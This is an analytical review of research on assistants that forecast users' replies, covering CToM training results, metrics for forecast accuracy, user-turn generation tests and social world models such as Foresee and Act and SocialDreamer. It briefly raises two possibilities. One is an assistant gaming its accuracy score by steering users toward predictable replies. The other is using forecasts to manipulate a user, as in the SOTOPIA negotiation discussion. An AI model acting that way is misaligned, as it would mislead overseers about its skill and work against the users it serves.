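Extra attempts help little unless the model has learned to use them. Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, told a small model only that its answer was wrong and let it try again. After training with several attempts, its score rose from 45.6% with one try to 52.5% with two. The same model trained on single attempts rose only from 42.3% to 43.2%. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, found one reason. In about 70% of the cases where a model trained on single attempts failed five times in a row, it gave exactly the same answer each time.

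CToM's published averages give a rough estimate of how much of its score came from later attempts. Conversations averaged 1.78 turns, so the user replied 0.78 times on average. Conversations with at least one reply averaged 2.24 replies. Dividing 0.78 by 2.24 shows that the user had to reply in about 35% of conversations. If no conversation broke off for some other reason, the other 65% ended with a correct first answer. The final score was 79.6%, so CToM went on to solve about two fifths of the problems it first got wrong.

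By the same calculation, the ablation without prediction supervision gets about 71% right at the first answer and later solves under a quarter of the rest. With the effort cost removed, the model with prediction supervision gets 68% right at the first answer and later solves 44% of the rest, compared with 70% and 24% for the model without it.

The whole gain in mathematics seems to come from the model correcting its answers after the user objects. Prediction supervision didn't improve the first visible answers, and may have made them slightly worse, even though the hidden loop is meant to fix answers before the user sees them. Perhaps training on the user's replies teaches the model to take more notice of them, or keeps it from settling on one answer and repeating it. Either way, the gain depends on the user being able to tell a wrong answer from a right one, which many people who ask for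 help with a problem can't do.

### Repairing failed programs

CToM showed the same strength in coding. Zeng and colleagues took the conversations in which the first program failed at least one unit test and tracked the score over later turns. CToM reached 38.4 after one more turn and 46.2 by the end, compared with 33.8 and 40.5 without prediction supervision. The untrained model stayed at 20.9 and plain GRPO at 30.0 because their conversations ended with the first program.

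The last of these comparisons makes CToM look better than it is. Plain GRPO averaged 48.9 over all conversations and 30.0 over those with a failing first program, so a little over a quarter of its first programs must have passed every test, compared with about one in ten for CToM. Plain GRPO usually asks a question before writing code, while CToM almost always shows a program first. Many of CToM's first programs therefore failed only because the user had not yet said what the function should do, and these are easy to fix.

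Without prediction supervision, about one in ten first programs also passed, so comparing 46.2 with 40.5 is fairer. The 5.7-point difference is evidence that prediction supervision improves the use of feedback, though the same doubts about a single training run apply.

### Revisions the user never saw

To measure the hidden loop more directly, Zeng and colleagues compared the first and last drafts within a single mathematics turn. A turn scores +1 if revision turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if neither happened. The self-revision gain is the average score over all turns with at least one revision. It was positive, and larger with prediction supervision than without, whether the assistant could revise once or three times. Three revisions also helped more than one. Forecasts also became more accurate with prediction supervision, so Zeng and colleagues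 conclude that more accurate forecasts go with larger improvements.

Better forecasting and better revision do go together, but only in comparisons between trained models. Each model wrote its own first drafts and decided which to revise. A model with more wrong drafts has more to gain from revising, and the calculation above suggests that CToM may well have started with more. Zeng and colleagues also did not sort the revisions within one model by whether the forecast behind them was accurate, so prediction supervision might have improved forecasting and revising separately.

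A fairly simple experiment could test whether the content of the forecast matters. Researchers could use one model and one set of drafts throughout, inserting an accurate forecast after some drafts, a forecast from a different problem after others, and a bare request to try again after the rest. If accurate forecasts produced the best revisions, the content would clearly matter. The bare request might work just as well, though. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, telling the model to try again raised its peak success rate by over 8% compared with a blank message. However, their models received that request only after a wrong answer, so it correctly indicated an error. A CToM forecast may be wrong, and a bare request inside the hidden loop would often follow a draft that was already right.

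### How much the user had to contribute

Prediction supervision reduced the number of user replies by 8% in coding, from 2.78 to 2.57 per conversation, and by 17% in writing, from 4.69 to 3.89. The number of words users wrote fell by similar proportions. The reduction in replies for writing is more than seven times its standard error, the clearest statistical result in the experiment. For coding, it is a little under twice its standard error. The count includes corrections as well as replies that just say "ok" to an acceptable draft.

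These figures cover only conversations with at least one reply. The restriction makes no difference in coding and writing, where the average number of replies is exactly one less than the average number of turns, as it would be if the user replied in every conversation. In mathematics, it excludes the roughly two thirds of conversations that ended at the first answer. Among the rest, CToM and the ablation needed almost the same number of replies on average, 2.24 and 2.28. Over all mathematics conversations, CToM needed more, about 0.78 compared with 0.66.

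In writing, the reduction in replies also depends on the effort penalty. When Zeng and colleagues removed the penalty, prediction supervision raised the number of replies from 4.79 to 5.00, the maximum in six turns. The assistant had learned to anticipate the user but had no incentive to stop asking for comments. In coding, prediction supervision reduced replies by about 9% even without the penalty.

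A count of replies also doesn't measure how much the user has to read. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that, with the number of questions held fixed, training an assistant to clarify requests lengthened each question by 22 to 37 words and each answer by 7 to 10. CToM's visible text was about a fifth shorter than the ablation's in coding and writing, but nearly twice as long in mathematics, at 541 tokens against 290.

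### Forcing the assistant to ask more questions

After training, CToM never asked a question in mathematics. Questions made up 2.9% of its decisions in coding and 32.7% in writing. To check whether training had simply stopped the model from trying questions, Zeng and colleagues added a small bonus for keeping all three actions (asking, drafting and committing) reasonably probable. They tried this on both CToM and the version trained on task score alone.

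| Version | Change in share of questions (percentage points) | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, CToM | +22.1 | −7.1 |
| Mathematics, task score alone | +36.8 | −4.2 |
| Coding, CToM | +17.8 | −2.1 |
| Coding, task score alone | +15.7 | −4.5 |
| Writing, CToM | +13.4 | −0.3 |
| Writing, task score alone | +8.1 | −0.3 |

The score fell in all six pairs, though the drops in writing could easily be due to chance. Asking more questions therefore doesn't improve the score by itself. In mathematics, this is because the problem is already complete and each question uses one of only four turns.

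The bonus also raised CToM's share of commits in mathematics from 2.4% to 9.6%. Because the conversation ends automatically at a correct answer, an assistant that commits is giving up with an answer the test has already rejected. Some of the 7.1-point difference may come from giving up early. The bonus also rewards the assistant for varying its actions, whether or not its questions are useful or well timed. The result is therefore evidence against asking questions roughly at random, but it provides little evidence about asking them with good reason.

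Research on software tasks has found something similar. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), as the number of clarifying questions grew, success levelled off and users could answer a smaller share of them. However, people may mind being asked less than a penalty for user effort implies. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), the average satisfaction rating was 5.3 for an assistant that asked clarifying questions and 4.9 for one that didn't, and only 17% of the participants who were asked questions thought that answering took extra effort. CToM's reward penalizes every user message equally, whether the user is answering a sensible question or correcting a bad draft.

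### Weighing quality against cost

Whether CToM is better overall depends on how much user effort a higher task score is worth. In *From Task Success to Productive Success*, Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026) propose a way to combine quality and effort into one score. They measure effort as the number of tokens the user writes plus half the number the assistant writes, on the grounds that reading is quicker than writing. They then express each session's quality and effort in standard deviations from the average for the same task, and subtract effort from quality. A session one standard deviation above average in quality and half a standard deviation above average in effort gets +0.5.

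They applied this to 226 sessions in which real people worked with an assistant to plan trips, analyze tables, summarize research or chart data. The quality ratings did not reflect how widely token use varied. Among travel plans with the top rating, it ranged from 854 to 60,324 tokens.

Zeng and colleagues don't publish the spread needed for the full calculation, but their averages are enough to work out token use, excluding the opening request. In coding, CToM uses about 299 tokens and the ablation without prediction supervision about 359. In writing, they use 567 and 705. Prediction supervision therefore gave a higher score with nearly a fifth fewer tokens in both domains. In mathematics, it raised the score by 1.8 points but used more tokens, about 302 against 170.

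The pattern is reversed when CToM is compared with plain GRPO. In mathematics, CToM scores higher and requires less user effort, since plain GRPO's long answers bring that effort to over 1,100 tokens. In writing, plain GRPO requires only about 177 tokens of effort because it never consults the user. CToM requires three times as much, including nearly four replies from the user, and gains 1.2 points of overlap with the reference article. CToM's reward favors this trade because its effort weight of 0.01 makes the greatest possible effort equivalent to only one point of task score, but a busy user might well find the gain too small for the extra effort.

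The right weight on effort probably differs between tasks too. Imai and colleagues found that sessions that took more effort tended to produce better research summaries (correlation +0.55) but worse charts (−0.48). Removing CToM's effort penalty added 0.4 user replies and 3.4 points in coding, but 1.1 replies and only 0.1 points in writing. A single weight for both domains is therefore too high for coding or too low for writing.

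Imai and colleagues also report that the assistant asked probing questions in 44% of its turns in the most productive quarter of sessions, and 27% in the least productive. This is weaker evidence against the forced-question result than it seems, because both groups averaged 1.81 probing questions per session. The productive sessions were about half as long, which is partly why they counted as productive, so the same number of questions made up a larger share of the turns. The questions did come earlier in the productive sessions, which fits the idea that timing matters more than quantity. Imai and colleagues state that these are only correlations.

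Their sessions also show why a single user rating won't settle the matter. Among sessions of similar quality, people were less satisfied with those that took more effort on the planning, table and research tasks. On the charting task, they were more confident in their result when it had taken them more effort. A trial of CToM with real users could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it asked about satisfaction or confidence.

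## How the accuracy of forecasts is measured

To measure a forecast's accuracy, researchers have to compare it with the reply the user actually sent and decide how similar the two must be to count as a match. Zeng and colleagues measured similarity in two ways, by counting shared words and by asking another language model for a rating. CToM's higher task scores don't show that its forecasts are accurate, because predicting a complaint that no user would make can still lead to a useful revision.

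### Shared words

Lexical F1 scores two texts by how many distinct words they share. A program puts both texts in lowercase, removes the punctuation and lists each different word once. If $A$ is the set of words in the forecast and $B$ is the set in the user's reply, then

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2 \times |A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|},$$

where the bars denote the number of words in a set and $\cap$ picks out the words that appear in both. The score is 1 if the two texts use exactly the same words, in any order, and 0 if they have none in common.

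Suppose the assistant forecasts "This is right" and the user replies "This is not right." The forecast has three distinct words, the reply has four, and they share three, so the score is 2 × 3/7, or 0.86, even though the forecast means the opposite of the reply. Suppose instead that the forecast is "The second step looks wrong" and the reply is "You made a mistake in step two." They have five and seven distinct words and share only "step", so the score is 2 × 1/12, or 0.17, although the assistant predicted the complaint correctly.

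Zeng and colleagues averaged the scores within each conversation and then across conversations, and multiplied the result by 100.

| Version | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 11.9 | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| CToM | 19.7 | 43.8 | 35.8 |
| CToM without prediction supervision | 14.0 | 12.8 | 15.8 |

The standard errors for the trained CToM models are 0.3 in mathematics, 2.1 in coding and 1.5 in writing, so the choice of test tasks can't explain the gaps in the table. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score slightly in mathematics and writing but not in coding.

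Nearly all of CToM's improvement came early. After 50 training updates, the scores were already 18.9, 42.4 and 42.5. Those updates cover a little over half of one pass through the training problems in mathematics, and fewer than four of the sixteen passes in the other two domains. This fast rise suggests that the model was mostly learning the simulator's style and recurring phrases, since learning what a particular user would object to should take longer.

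In writing, the score then fell from 42.5 to 35.8, a drop of almost three standard errors. The model may have begun to memorize the replies to its 500 training requests, or its later drafts may have drawn replies that were harder to predict, since each version of the model is scored on replies from its own conversations. For the same reason, an assistant could improve its score by writing drafts that get more predictable replies. There is no sign that CToM did so by making the user terser. The average reply was about as long with prediction supervision as without it (27 versus 26 tokens in coding, 22 versus 23 in writing).

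More than half of the improvement in mathematics may come from the model learning to write a forecast at all. Pairs in which the forecast or the reply is empty or missing score zero, and they made up 28% of the untrained model's pairs (1,540 of 5,495) but only about 2% at later checkpoints. Without them, the untrained model would score roughly 16.5 and CToM roughly 20. Learning to write a forecast still helps the loop, because the classifier treats an empty forecast as satisfaction and sends the draft.

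### Ratings from a language model

Zeng and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate the forecasts, to check that the improvement didn't come only from copying the user's wording. GPT-4o-mini read the task, the draft the user saw, the forecast and the actual reply, then rated from 0 to 1 how well the forecast had anticipated the substance of the reply. CToM's average ratings were 0.466 in mathematics, 0.471 in coding and 0.417 in writing. Without prediction supervision, they were 0.299, 0.304 and 0.330.

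The judge's instructions define a rating of 0.2 as a poor match, 0.4 as a weak match, and 0.6 as a moderate match. A weak match is partly related to the reply but substantially different in meaning or intent, while a moderate match goes in the right direction but lacks key specifics. CToM's forecasts therefore average slightly better than a weak match. Without prediction supervision, the average is between poor and weak.

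Zeng and colleagues report only averages, and an average near 0.45 could mean that almost every forecast was a weak match, or that half were nearly perfect and half were useless. The second case would be much more useful to an assistant deciding whether to revise, especially if it could tell which half a forecast belonged to.

The judge rated CToM's forecasts in mathematics and coding almost equally, and prediction supervision raised its ratings by 16.7 points in both, even though CToM's lexical F1 is less than half as high in mathematics. Zeng and colleagues suggest that F1 is lower there because complaints about a specific step in a solution are harder to anticipate. Given the similar ratings, the low F1 probably reflects the many ways of wording an objection. In coding, prediction supervision raised F1 by 31 points, nearly twice its effect on the ratings, so much of that F1 gain probably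 comes from matching the user's exact wording.

The judge also requires a forecast to sound like the user speaking, as in "Why do we divide here?" If the assistant writes "The user will ask why we divide here," the rating is zero, however accurate the content. The rule makes sense for CToM, whose loop puts the forecast where the user's message would go and then has the model respond to it. However, it means the ratings measure format as well as accuracy. Prediction supervision trains on replies in the user's own voice, so it could raise the ratings just by stopping the model from writing in the third person. All versions have instructions to write in the first person, which should limit the problem, but Zeng and colleagues don't report how many forecasts got a zero for this reason or whether they checked the judge's ratings against human ones.

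### How well a stock reply would do

Zeng and colleagues don't report how well an assistant would score by always guessing a stock reply such as "ok". CToM's forecasts have to beat that score to show skill, just as a weather forecaster in a desert has to do better than always predicting sunshine, which would be right on most days.

In coding, always forecasting "ok" might do nearly as well as CToM. The simulated user is instructed to reply "ok" whenever a program appears to meet its specification, and the assistant should commit only once the user has no more objections. Of CToM's decisions in coding, 70.2% were to draft and 26.9% were to commit. If every commit followed an "ok", then about 38% of the replies to drafts were "ok". Always forecasting "ok" would score 100 on those replies and close to 0 on the rest, for an average F1 of about 38, compared with CToM's 43.8. The true average would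 be somewhat higher than 38, because each conversation counts equally, however many drafts it contains.

This estimate is rough, and it would be too high if the assistant sometimes committed despite a complaint. But it suggests that most of the jump from 14.0 to 43.8 could come from replacing "Looks good, thanks" with "ok". The judge's ratings don't rule this out. If the judge gave full marks to "ok" when the user said "ok" and none otherwise, always guessing "ok" would score about 0.4, compared with CToM's 0.47. An assistant that always expects approval would also never revise, so the hidden loop would be pointless.

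Stock replies may affect the mathematics ratings too. Zeng and colleagues report that they count a mathematics conversation as zero if it has no reply to forecast, whereas they exclude such conversations in coding and writing. About 65% of CToM's mathematics conversations ended at the first answer. If all of them counted as zero, the average rating couldn't exceed 35, yet it was 46.6. The accuracy test therefore probably included replies to correct final answers, which would mostly be easily predicted expressions of satisfaction.

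In writing tasks, always guessing "ok" would fail because the simulated user is told to name the most important fault in any draft it sees. The obvious constant guess there is a vague complaint that something is missing. The instruction also means that a perfectly accurate assistant would forecast a complaint about every draft, so it would use all three revisions no matter how good the first draft was. Its forecasts could still help it improve the draft, but they couldn't help it decide whether to revise.

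### The forecasts that trigger revisions

The accuracy scores cover only the last forecast in each hidden loop, the one about the draft the user saw. In the earlier temperature example, they would leave out the two predicted complaints and count the final forecast, "Looks good, thanks", as a failure because the user brought up the −999 readings.

The loop normally stops when the assistant predicts that the user will be satisfied, so except where it ran out of revisions, the scores measure how well it predicts replies to drafts it rates as good. They don't cover the forecasts that lead it to discard a draft, which are the reason for having the loop. Zeng and colleagues already generate counterfactual replies to discarded drafts during training. Doing the same on the test tasks would be enough to score these forecasts, though a simulator's counterfactual reply is not quite the same as a reply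 to a draft it actually received.

As well as overall accuracy, researchers need to report what share of the predicted objections were real and what share of the real objections the assistant predicted, because an assistant that never predicts an objection can be as accurate overall as one that predicts many of them correctly. Suppose the user would object to 30 of 100 drafts. One assistant predicts objections to 40 drafts, including 20 of those 30. It is right about those 20 and about 50 drafts that the user would accept, or 70 in total. A second assistant always predicts "ok" and is also right about 70 drafts, but it misses all 30 objections. For the first assistant, half of the predicted objections were real, and two thirds of the real objections were predicted.

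*UXBench Pro* (2026), a test for user simulators, partly does this. It has a simulator continue 150 real conversations in the user's place and compares the results with what the person wrote. It separately scores the feedback the user expressed, the meaning of the messages and the style of interaction, because a simulator can write like a user without behaving like one. For CToM, the feedback score would be the most informative, since the classifier checks only for signs of dissatisfaction.

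### Predicting what real people write

All of CToM's accuracy figures come from a simulated user, and real people seem much harder to predict. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people to chat with one of 20 language models about tasks they chose themselves. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 then predicted the person's next message from parts of these conversations. Another of the three models scored each prediction for meaning, ignoring wording and style. The average score was 21.6 out of 100, where 25 means minimal overlap (a vague or incidental connection) and 50 means a partial match.

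Participants had also privately noted why they sent each message and what they thought of each answer. When the models were given these notes, the average rose to 30.6, but they still usually missed the core of the next message. Stronger models have appeared since, but much of the difficulty seems to come from the task itself, because a person can continue a conversation in many reasonable ways.

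These scores aren't directly comparable with CToM's, because the scales differ and the three models had no training on the people they were predicting. CToM also had an easier target, because it was predicting simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models playing users tend to write predictable messages, whereas real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and express frustration. It also notes that researchers still disagree about how to measure a simulator's resemblance to people.

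In the data from Jin and colleagues, 72.2% of the reactions that participants noted were plain approval, so a forecast that always guessed approval might be right about that often with real users. Only 2.9% of participants' messages asked for another attempt at an earlier task or a revision of it. Complaints may be more common in demanding work than in these ten-minute tasks, many of which were about travel, food or daily life. If they are this rare, though, an assistant needs very precise forecasts, or most of the drafts it revises will already be good. Suppose 3 drafts in 100 would lead to a request for revision, and the assistant predicts all three but also wrongly flags a tenth of the others. Then about 10 of its 13 revisions would be unnecessary.

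Comparing one forecast with one reply also penalizes an assistant when several replies were about equally likely and it predicted a different one. Perplexity avoids this by using the probability the model gave to the actual reply. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, and roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step. A model that gives each token of the reply a probability of 0.9 has a perplexity of about 1.1, while a probability of 0.1 gives a perplexity of 10. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) used this measure on messages that people had written to language models. Models trained specifically to write users' messages had lower perplexity than ordinary assistants playing the user, and the difference was largest for the opening message.

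CToM's prediction loss is the same kind of quantity, so Zeng and colleagues could also report it for unseen tasks and discarded drafts. But it wouldn't measure the accuracy of the written forecast that the loop acts on.

### Letting the model write the user's turn

In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) tested whether models without training like CToM's can produce a sensible user reply. They gave a model a question and let it answer. They then added the marker that opens a user's turn and let the same model continue writing, with no instruction to predict or imitate anyone. They tested 11 open models: eight from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models and GLM-4.7. The questions came from five existing tests of school mathematics, graduate-level science and following precise instructions.

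Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether the resulting text was a genuine follow-up, meaning that it referred to, reacted to or built on something specific in the conversation. For example, "The concise version is too long. Please shorten it further" counted as genuine when it followed two draft cover letters, but repeating the original question did not.

The first round used a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable one. Across the eight Qwen3.5 models, accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, rose with size from 41.6% to 96.8%, but no model produced genuine follow-ups more than 1% of the time. The largest model produced them 0.8% of the time, and five of the eight produced none.

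The models failed in different ways. Qwen3.5 models mostly repeated the original question word for word, the gpt-oss models tended to restate the assistant's answer, and GLM-4.7 often wrote out a plan as if it were still the assistant. These look more like habits from training than failures to understand the conversation. Much of a model's training may consist of single questions and answers, after which a new user turn usually starts something unrelated. Shekkizhar and colleagues accept that this may be part of the cause, but argue that their test should detect exactly this lack of experience with follow-up replies.

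At a temperature of 1, where the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, follow-ups became much more common. Qwen3.5-27B's follow-up rate rose from 0% to 22% on GSM8K and from 1.5% to 35.9% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest set of science questions. Bigger models were still not reliably better. On the instruction-following test IFBench, the largest Qwen3.5 model reached 43.7%, but a model with about a fortieth as many parameters reached 36%. One of the gpt-oss models stayed at 0.1% on GSM8K.

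Sampling shows that several of these models can write a reasonable user reply even when it isn't their most probable continuation. CToM explicitly asks the model for the user's likely reply instead of relying on what it writes by default. A model with a near-zero rate in this test may therefore still be able to forecast when asked.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also changed the assistant's answer to see whether the user's turn would change. In one control, they cut off the last quarter of the answer or the last 25 tokens, whichever was longer. On GSM8K, the rate of genuine follow-ups rose from 1% to 55% for GLM-4.7 and from 0% to 24.2% for gpt-oss-120b, but stayed at 0% for Qwen3.5-27B. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120b reached 65.7%. The result for the smaller gpt-oss-20b is unclear. It produced follow-ups to 18.7% of the shortened answers, but the paper's tables give both 1.0% and 20.7% as its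 rate for complete answers.

The other control added a generic question, such as "What do you think?", to the end of the answer. On IFBench, this raised the follow-up rate from 1.3% to 25.7% for gpt-oss-120b. GLM-4.7's text changed in 99% of cases, but its rate rose only from 4.7% to 5.0%. The largest Qwen3.5 model's rate fell from 7.7% to 4.7%.

The controls show that some models take the assistant's answer into account when they write the user's turn. But the truncation result is weak evidence of foresight. One reply that counted as genuine was "Complete your answer," which almost anyone might say when an answer stops in the middle of a calculation. A model can write that reply just by noticing the break, without any idea of what this user wants.

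### How far to trust the follow-up rate

To check the judge, Shekkizhar and colleagues had AI researchers label sets of 100 conversations without seeing the judge's decisions or which model had written the text. The judge agreed with them on 90.5% of the conversations. Since most of the texts were not genuine follow-ups, the two would often have agreed by chance, so the paper also reports kappa, which corrects for this. Kappa is

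$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_c$ is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.726, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 65% of the conversations.

That is good agreement for this kind of judgment, but Shekkizhar and colleagues' earlier judge, the smaller model GPT-5.4-nano, had a kappa of only 0.311 with the human labels and would have changed some of the findings. When they replaced it, gpt-oss-120b's rate on a set of health conversations fell from 21.2% to 4.8%. Zeng and colleagues' results may be just as sensitive to the choice of judge, although a judge that was too generous or too strict with every version equally would not change how the versions compare.

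Shekkizhar and colleagues then tested whether training a model to collaborate changes its follow-up rate. They applied the CollabLLM recipe, which rewards an assistant for how the rest of the conversation goes, to a Qwen3.5 model with about 2 billion parameters. They trained one version to copy example conversations and another with reinforcement learning. The training targeted only the assistant's side of the conversation.

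| Version | GSM8K accuracy | Follow-ups, IFBench | Follow-ups, GPQA Diamond | Follow-ups, health conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 36.7 |
| Copying examples | 40.3 | 48.0 | 46.0 | 54.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.4 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 46.5 |

All figures are percentages. The untrained model's results, in the first row, depended heavily on the setting. It produced follow-ups in 1% or 2% of cases on the standard tests but in 36.7% on the health conversations, where it continued an exchange between a person and an assistant.

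Training the model to copy examples produced the most follow-ups and the worst mathematics. The model may simply have learned from about 5,000 multi-turn conversations that a user's next message usually continues the conversation, so a higher follow-up rate doesn't guarantee a better assistant. Reinforcement learning raised the rate less but preserved the model's accuracy. That is more encouraging, though the result comes from a single small model.

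This doesn't necessarily contradict CToM, where reinforcement learning without prediction supervision did little to improve the forecasts, because the two experiments measure different things. A follow-up can be genuine without resembling what the user would have said, and Shekkizhar and colleagues state that their test doesn't measure whether a model recovers a real person's reply. Training on conversations might well teach a model how users generally respond without teaching it to match a given user's replies, which takes practice on those replies.

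### Plausible replies and particular people

After an explanation of the snowball problem, a user might plausibly ask why the melting rate is eight an hour, ask for a version suitable for a seven-year-old, or ask for another problem of the same kind. Only the request for a child's version would be a reason to rewrite the explanation before sending it, and only if this user was likely to make it. An assistant that predicted one of the three at random would get a perfect score on a test of plausibility and still send many users an explanation they didn't want.

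To test whether a system uses knowledge of a particular person, a study needs a control in which the system has the wrong person's information. *Before You Say It* (Samaradivakara, Liang and colleagues, 2026) included this control. Fourteen people wore a smartwatch that recorded their everyday conversations for seven to ten days, more than 1,000 hours in all. A language model inferred rules about each person's habits from their earlier conversations, for instance that someone deflects when an authority figure challenges them but not when a peer does. The model then used these rules to predict the purpose of the person's next remark, such as deflecting or asking for clarification, but not its wording.

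On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions scored 0.597 with the person's own rules, 0.460 with the rules of another participant chosen at random, and 0.463 with only the current conversation. Another person's rules therefore did not help. The study had only fourteen participants, and they were talking to other people rather than to an assistant, but the comparison is clear evidence that the improvement came from information about the specific person.

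Researchers could run a similar control on CToM. They could give two simulated users the same public request but different private specifications, show both the same draft, and check whether each forecast matched its own user's reply better than the other user's. It shouldn't match better until the users have said different things, because the assistant can't tell them apart before then. If it still didn't match better after several messages, the forecasts would be generic. Even a good result would show only that the assistant had learned from what each user revealed, because CToM's simulated users all follow the same instructions within each domain and have no lasting individual habits to learn.

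## Forecasting reactions without extra training: Foresee and Act, SocialDreamer and ADAPT

CToM's assistant learned to forecast from thousands of simulated replies. Other systems instruct an existing model, without this training, to predict the other party's reaction before it sends each message. This works with commercial models whose parameters outsiders can't change, but the forecasts don't improve with practice, and every message takes several extra model calls.

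### One message, one imagined reaction

Foresee and Act is the simplest of these systems. Zhou, Liu and colleagues designed it in *Social World Models* (2025) for agents, which are models that pursue a goal over several turns. At each turn, the agent drafts a message. A second model, called the social world model, reads the conversation and the draft and predicts what happens next. It writes the prediction as a form with fixed fields for the situation and for what each participant has noticed, privately thinks, and will do. The agent then uses the predicted thoughts to rewrite its draft, with instructions to better achieve its own goal.

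Suppose someone selling an antique chair drafts the message "I can't go below $95." The model might predict that the buyer thinks the chair is overpriced and is about to leave. The seller could then keep the price but offer free delivery.

CToM's loop keeps a draft unchanged if the predicted reply shows a satisfied user, whereas Foresee and Act refines every draft. Foresee and Act also makes only one prediction, one step ahead. Zhou and colleagues expect that looking further ahead could help, but it would take more computation, and errors in the imagined conversation would build up.

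One model can predict the reply while another writes the messages. Some evidence for separating the two jobs comes from a reading test in which characters move objects while others are out of the room, and the model must work out where someone believes an object is. OpenAI's o1 answered 83.5% of the questions correctly from the story alone, and 94.3% when it also had a form that the smaller o3-mini had filled in from the same story, even though o3-mini's own score was only about 82%. A model can apparently be better at recording who knows what than at drawing conclusions from it. Still, the answers to these questions follow from the story, whereas many different replies to an unsent message are possible.

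### A test in which each side has its own goal

Foresee and Act and its successor SocialDreamer were built for conversations like the chair sale, and their main test comes from *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). Two agents play characters in an everyday situation, each with a private goal, and talk for up to 20 turns. In one scenario, the chair's advertised price is $100, the buyer wants to pay $80, and the seller wants to get $90. A language model then rates each agent from 0 to 10 on how far it achieved its goal, and separately on six other qualities, such as whether it behaved believably and whether the relationship improved.

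SOTOPIA-hard consists of the 20 tasks that were most difficult for GPT-4. On these tasks, GPT-4's average goal score was 4.85 when its partner was a person, while people averaged about 6. GPT-4's ratings of other models are reasonably good for goals, where their correlation with human ratings was 0.71, but the correlation was only 0.33 for knowledge gained and 0.22 for keeping secrets.

The goal score measures how well an agent achieves its own goal, which may be quite different from helping the other party. If a forecast helps the seller get $90 for the chair, the seller's score rises and the buyer pays $10 more than planned. A chat assistant is supposed to pursue its user's goals, so a high score here shows at most that the agent can use a forecast, a skill that could also be used to manipulate a user.

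### Which pairings gained

Zhou and colleagues ran Foresee and Act 100 times on SOTOPIA-hard for each combination of models, always with GPT-4o as the partner. They used o3, o1, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick both as agents and as social world models, which allows 16 pairings. Most pairings beat the same agent without forecasts, by up to 18%.

Forecasts from o1 helped other agents, but Llama 4 Maverick did worse with them than without. Zhou and colleagues also compare Llama directly with GPT-4.1. Llama was much the weaker agent without forecasts, scoring about 4.5 against about 6.0, but the two were practically equal as sources of forecasts, with scores of 6.36 and 6.34. This fits the reading test. An agent has to be able to turn a prediction into a better message, and some agents seem to do worse when they try.

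The 18% figure needs some caution because it is the best of many comparisons. On a baseline of 6.0, it would be a gain of about 1.1 points. If goal scores have a standard deviation of 3 between conversations, which is plausible on a scale from 0 to 10, the difference between two averages of 100 conversations would have a standard error of about 0.4. Even if forecasts had no effect, the largest gain among 16 pairings would probably be around 0.7 points by chance. The improvement in most pairings is better evidence that forecasts help than the size of the largest gain.

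Zhou and colleagues also ran 100 conversations in cooperative settings, such as two people at a party trying to find out which friends they have in common, and 100 in competitive settings, such as two people haggling over trading a television for a laptop. The agent was o1, and o3 made the predictions. Forecasts helped in both settings, but more in the competitive one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the agent can anticipate an opponent's moves and respond strategically.

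There may be another reason for the difference. To find a mutual friend, each person needs to learn whom the other knows. They can simply ask, whereas a forecast can't provide that information, just as it couldn't reveal the −999 rule in the temperature example. Hagglers have reasons not to answer honestly, so guessing is more useful with them. If this is right, forecasting helps least in the kind of conversation that most resembles an assistant working with its user.

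### Several guesses about the other person

Foresee and Act relies on a single predicted reaction, which can easily be wrong, and has no way to represent doubt about it. *SocialDreamer* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping several hypotheses about the other person, each with a probability. For each message it considers, the system predicts several possible replies under each hypothesis and the situation that would follow. It rates how much each outcome would advance the agent's goal, weights the ratings by probability, and uses them to refine the message. When the real reply arrives, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the reply best.

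Sun and colleagues illustrate this last step with Alice, who asks Bob to extend a deadline. The numbers here are invented. Before asking, Alice thinks there is a 40% chance that Bob is flexible and a 60% chance that he is under pressure to refuse. She predicts three possible replies. Bob actually says, "What's holding it up?", and the last column shows how closely each predicted reply resembles this.

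| Predicted reply | Probability if flexible | Probability if under pressure | Match with the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the reason | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Agrees at once | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refuses | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

For each hypothesis, the system multiplies each reply's probability by its match and adds up the results. This gives 0.54 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.58 if Bob is flexible, and 0.18 + 0.01 + 0.07 = 0.26 if he is under pressure. Bayes' rule then weights these by the original probabilities:

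$$P(\text{flexible} \mid \text{reply}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.58}{0.4 \times 0.58 + 0.6 \times 0.26} \approx 0.60.$$

Bob is now more likely to be flexible than not, and this can change what Alice should say next. Suppose that explaining her reasons in full has a 90% chance of winning the extension if Bob is flexible and a 20% chance if he is under pressure. Suppose also that offering to hand in half the work on time has a 60% chance if he is flexible and a 50% chance if he is under pressure. At the original 40% probability that Bob is flexible, the offer is the better choice, with a 54% chance of success against 48% for the explanation. At 60%, the explanation is better, with a 62% chance against 56% for the offer.

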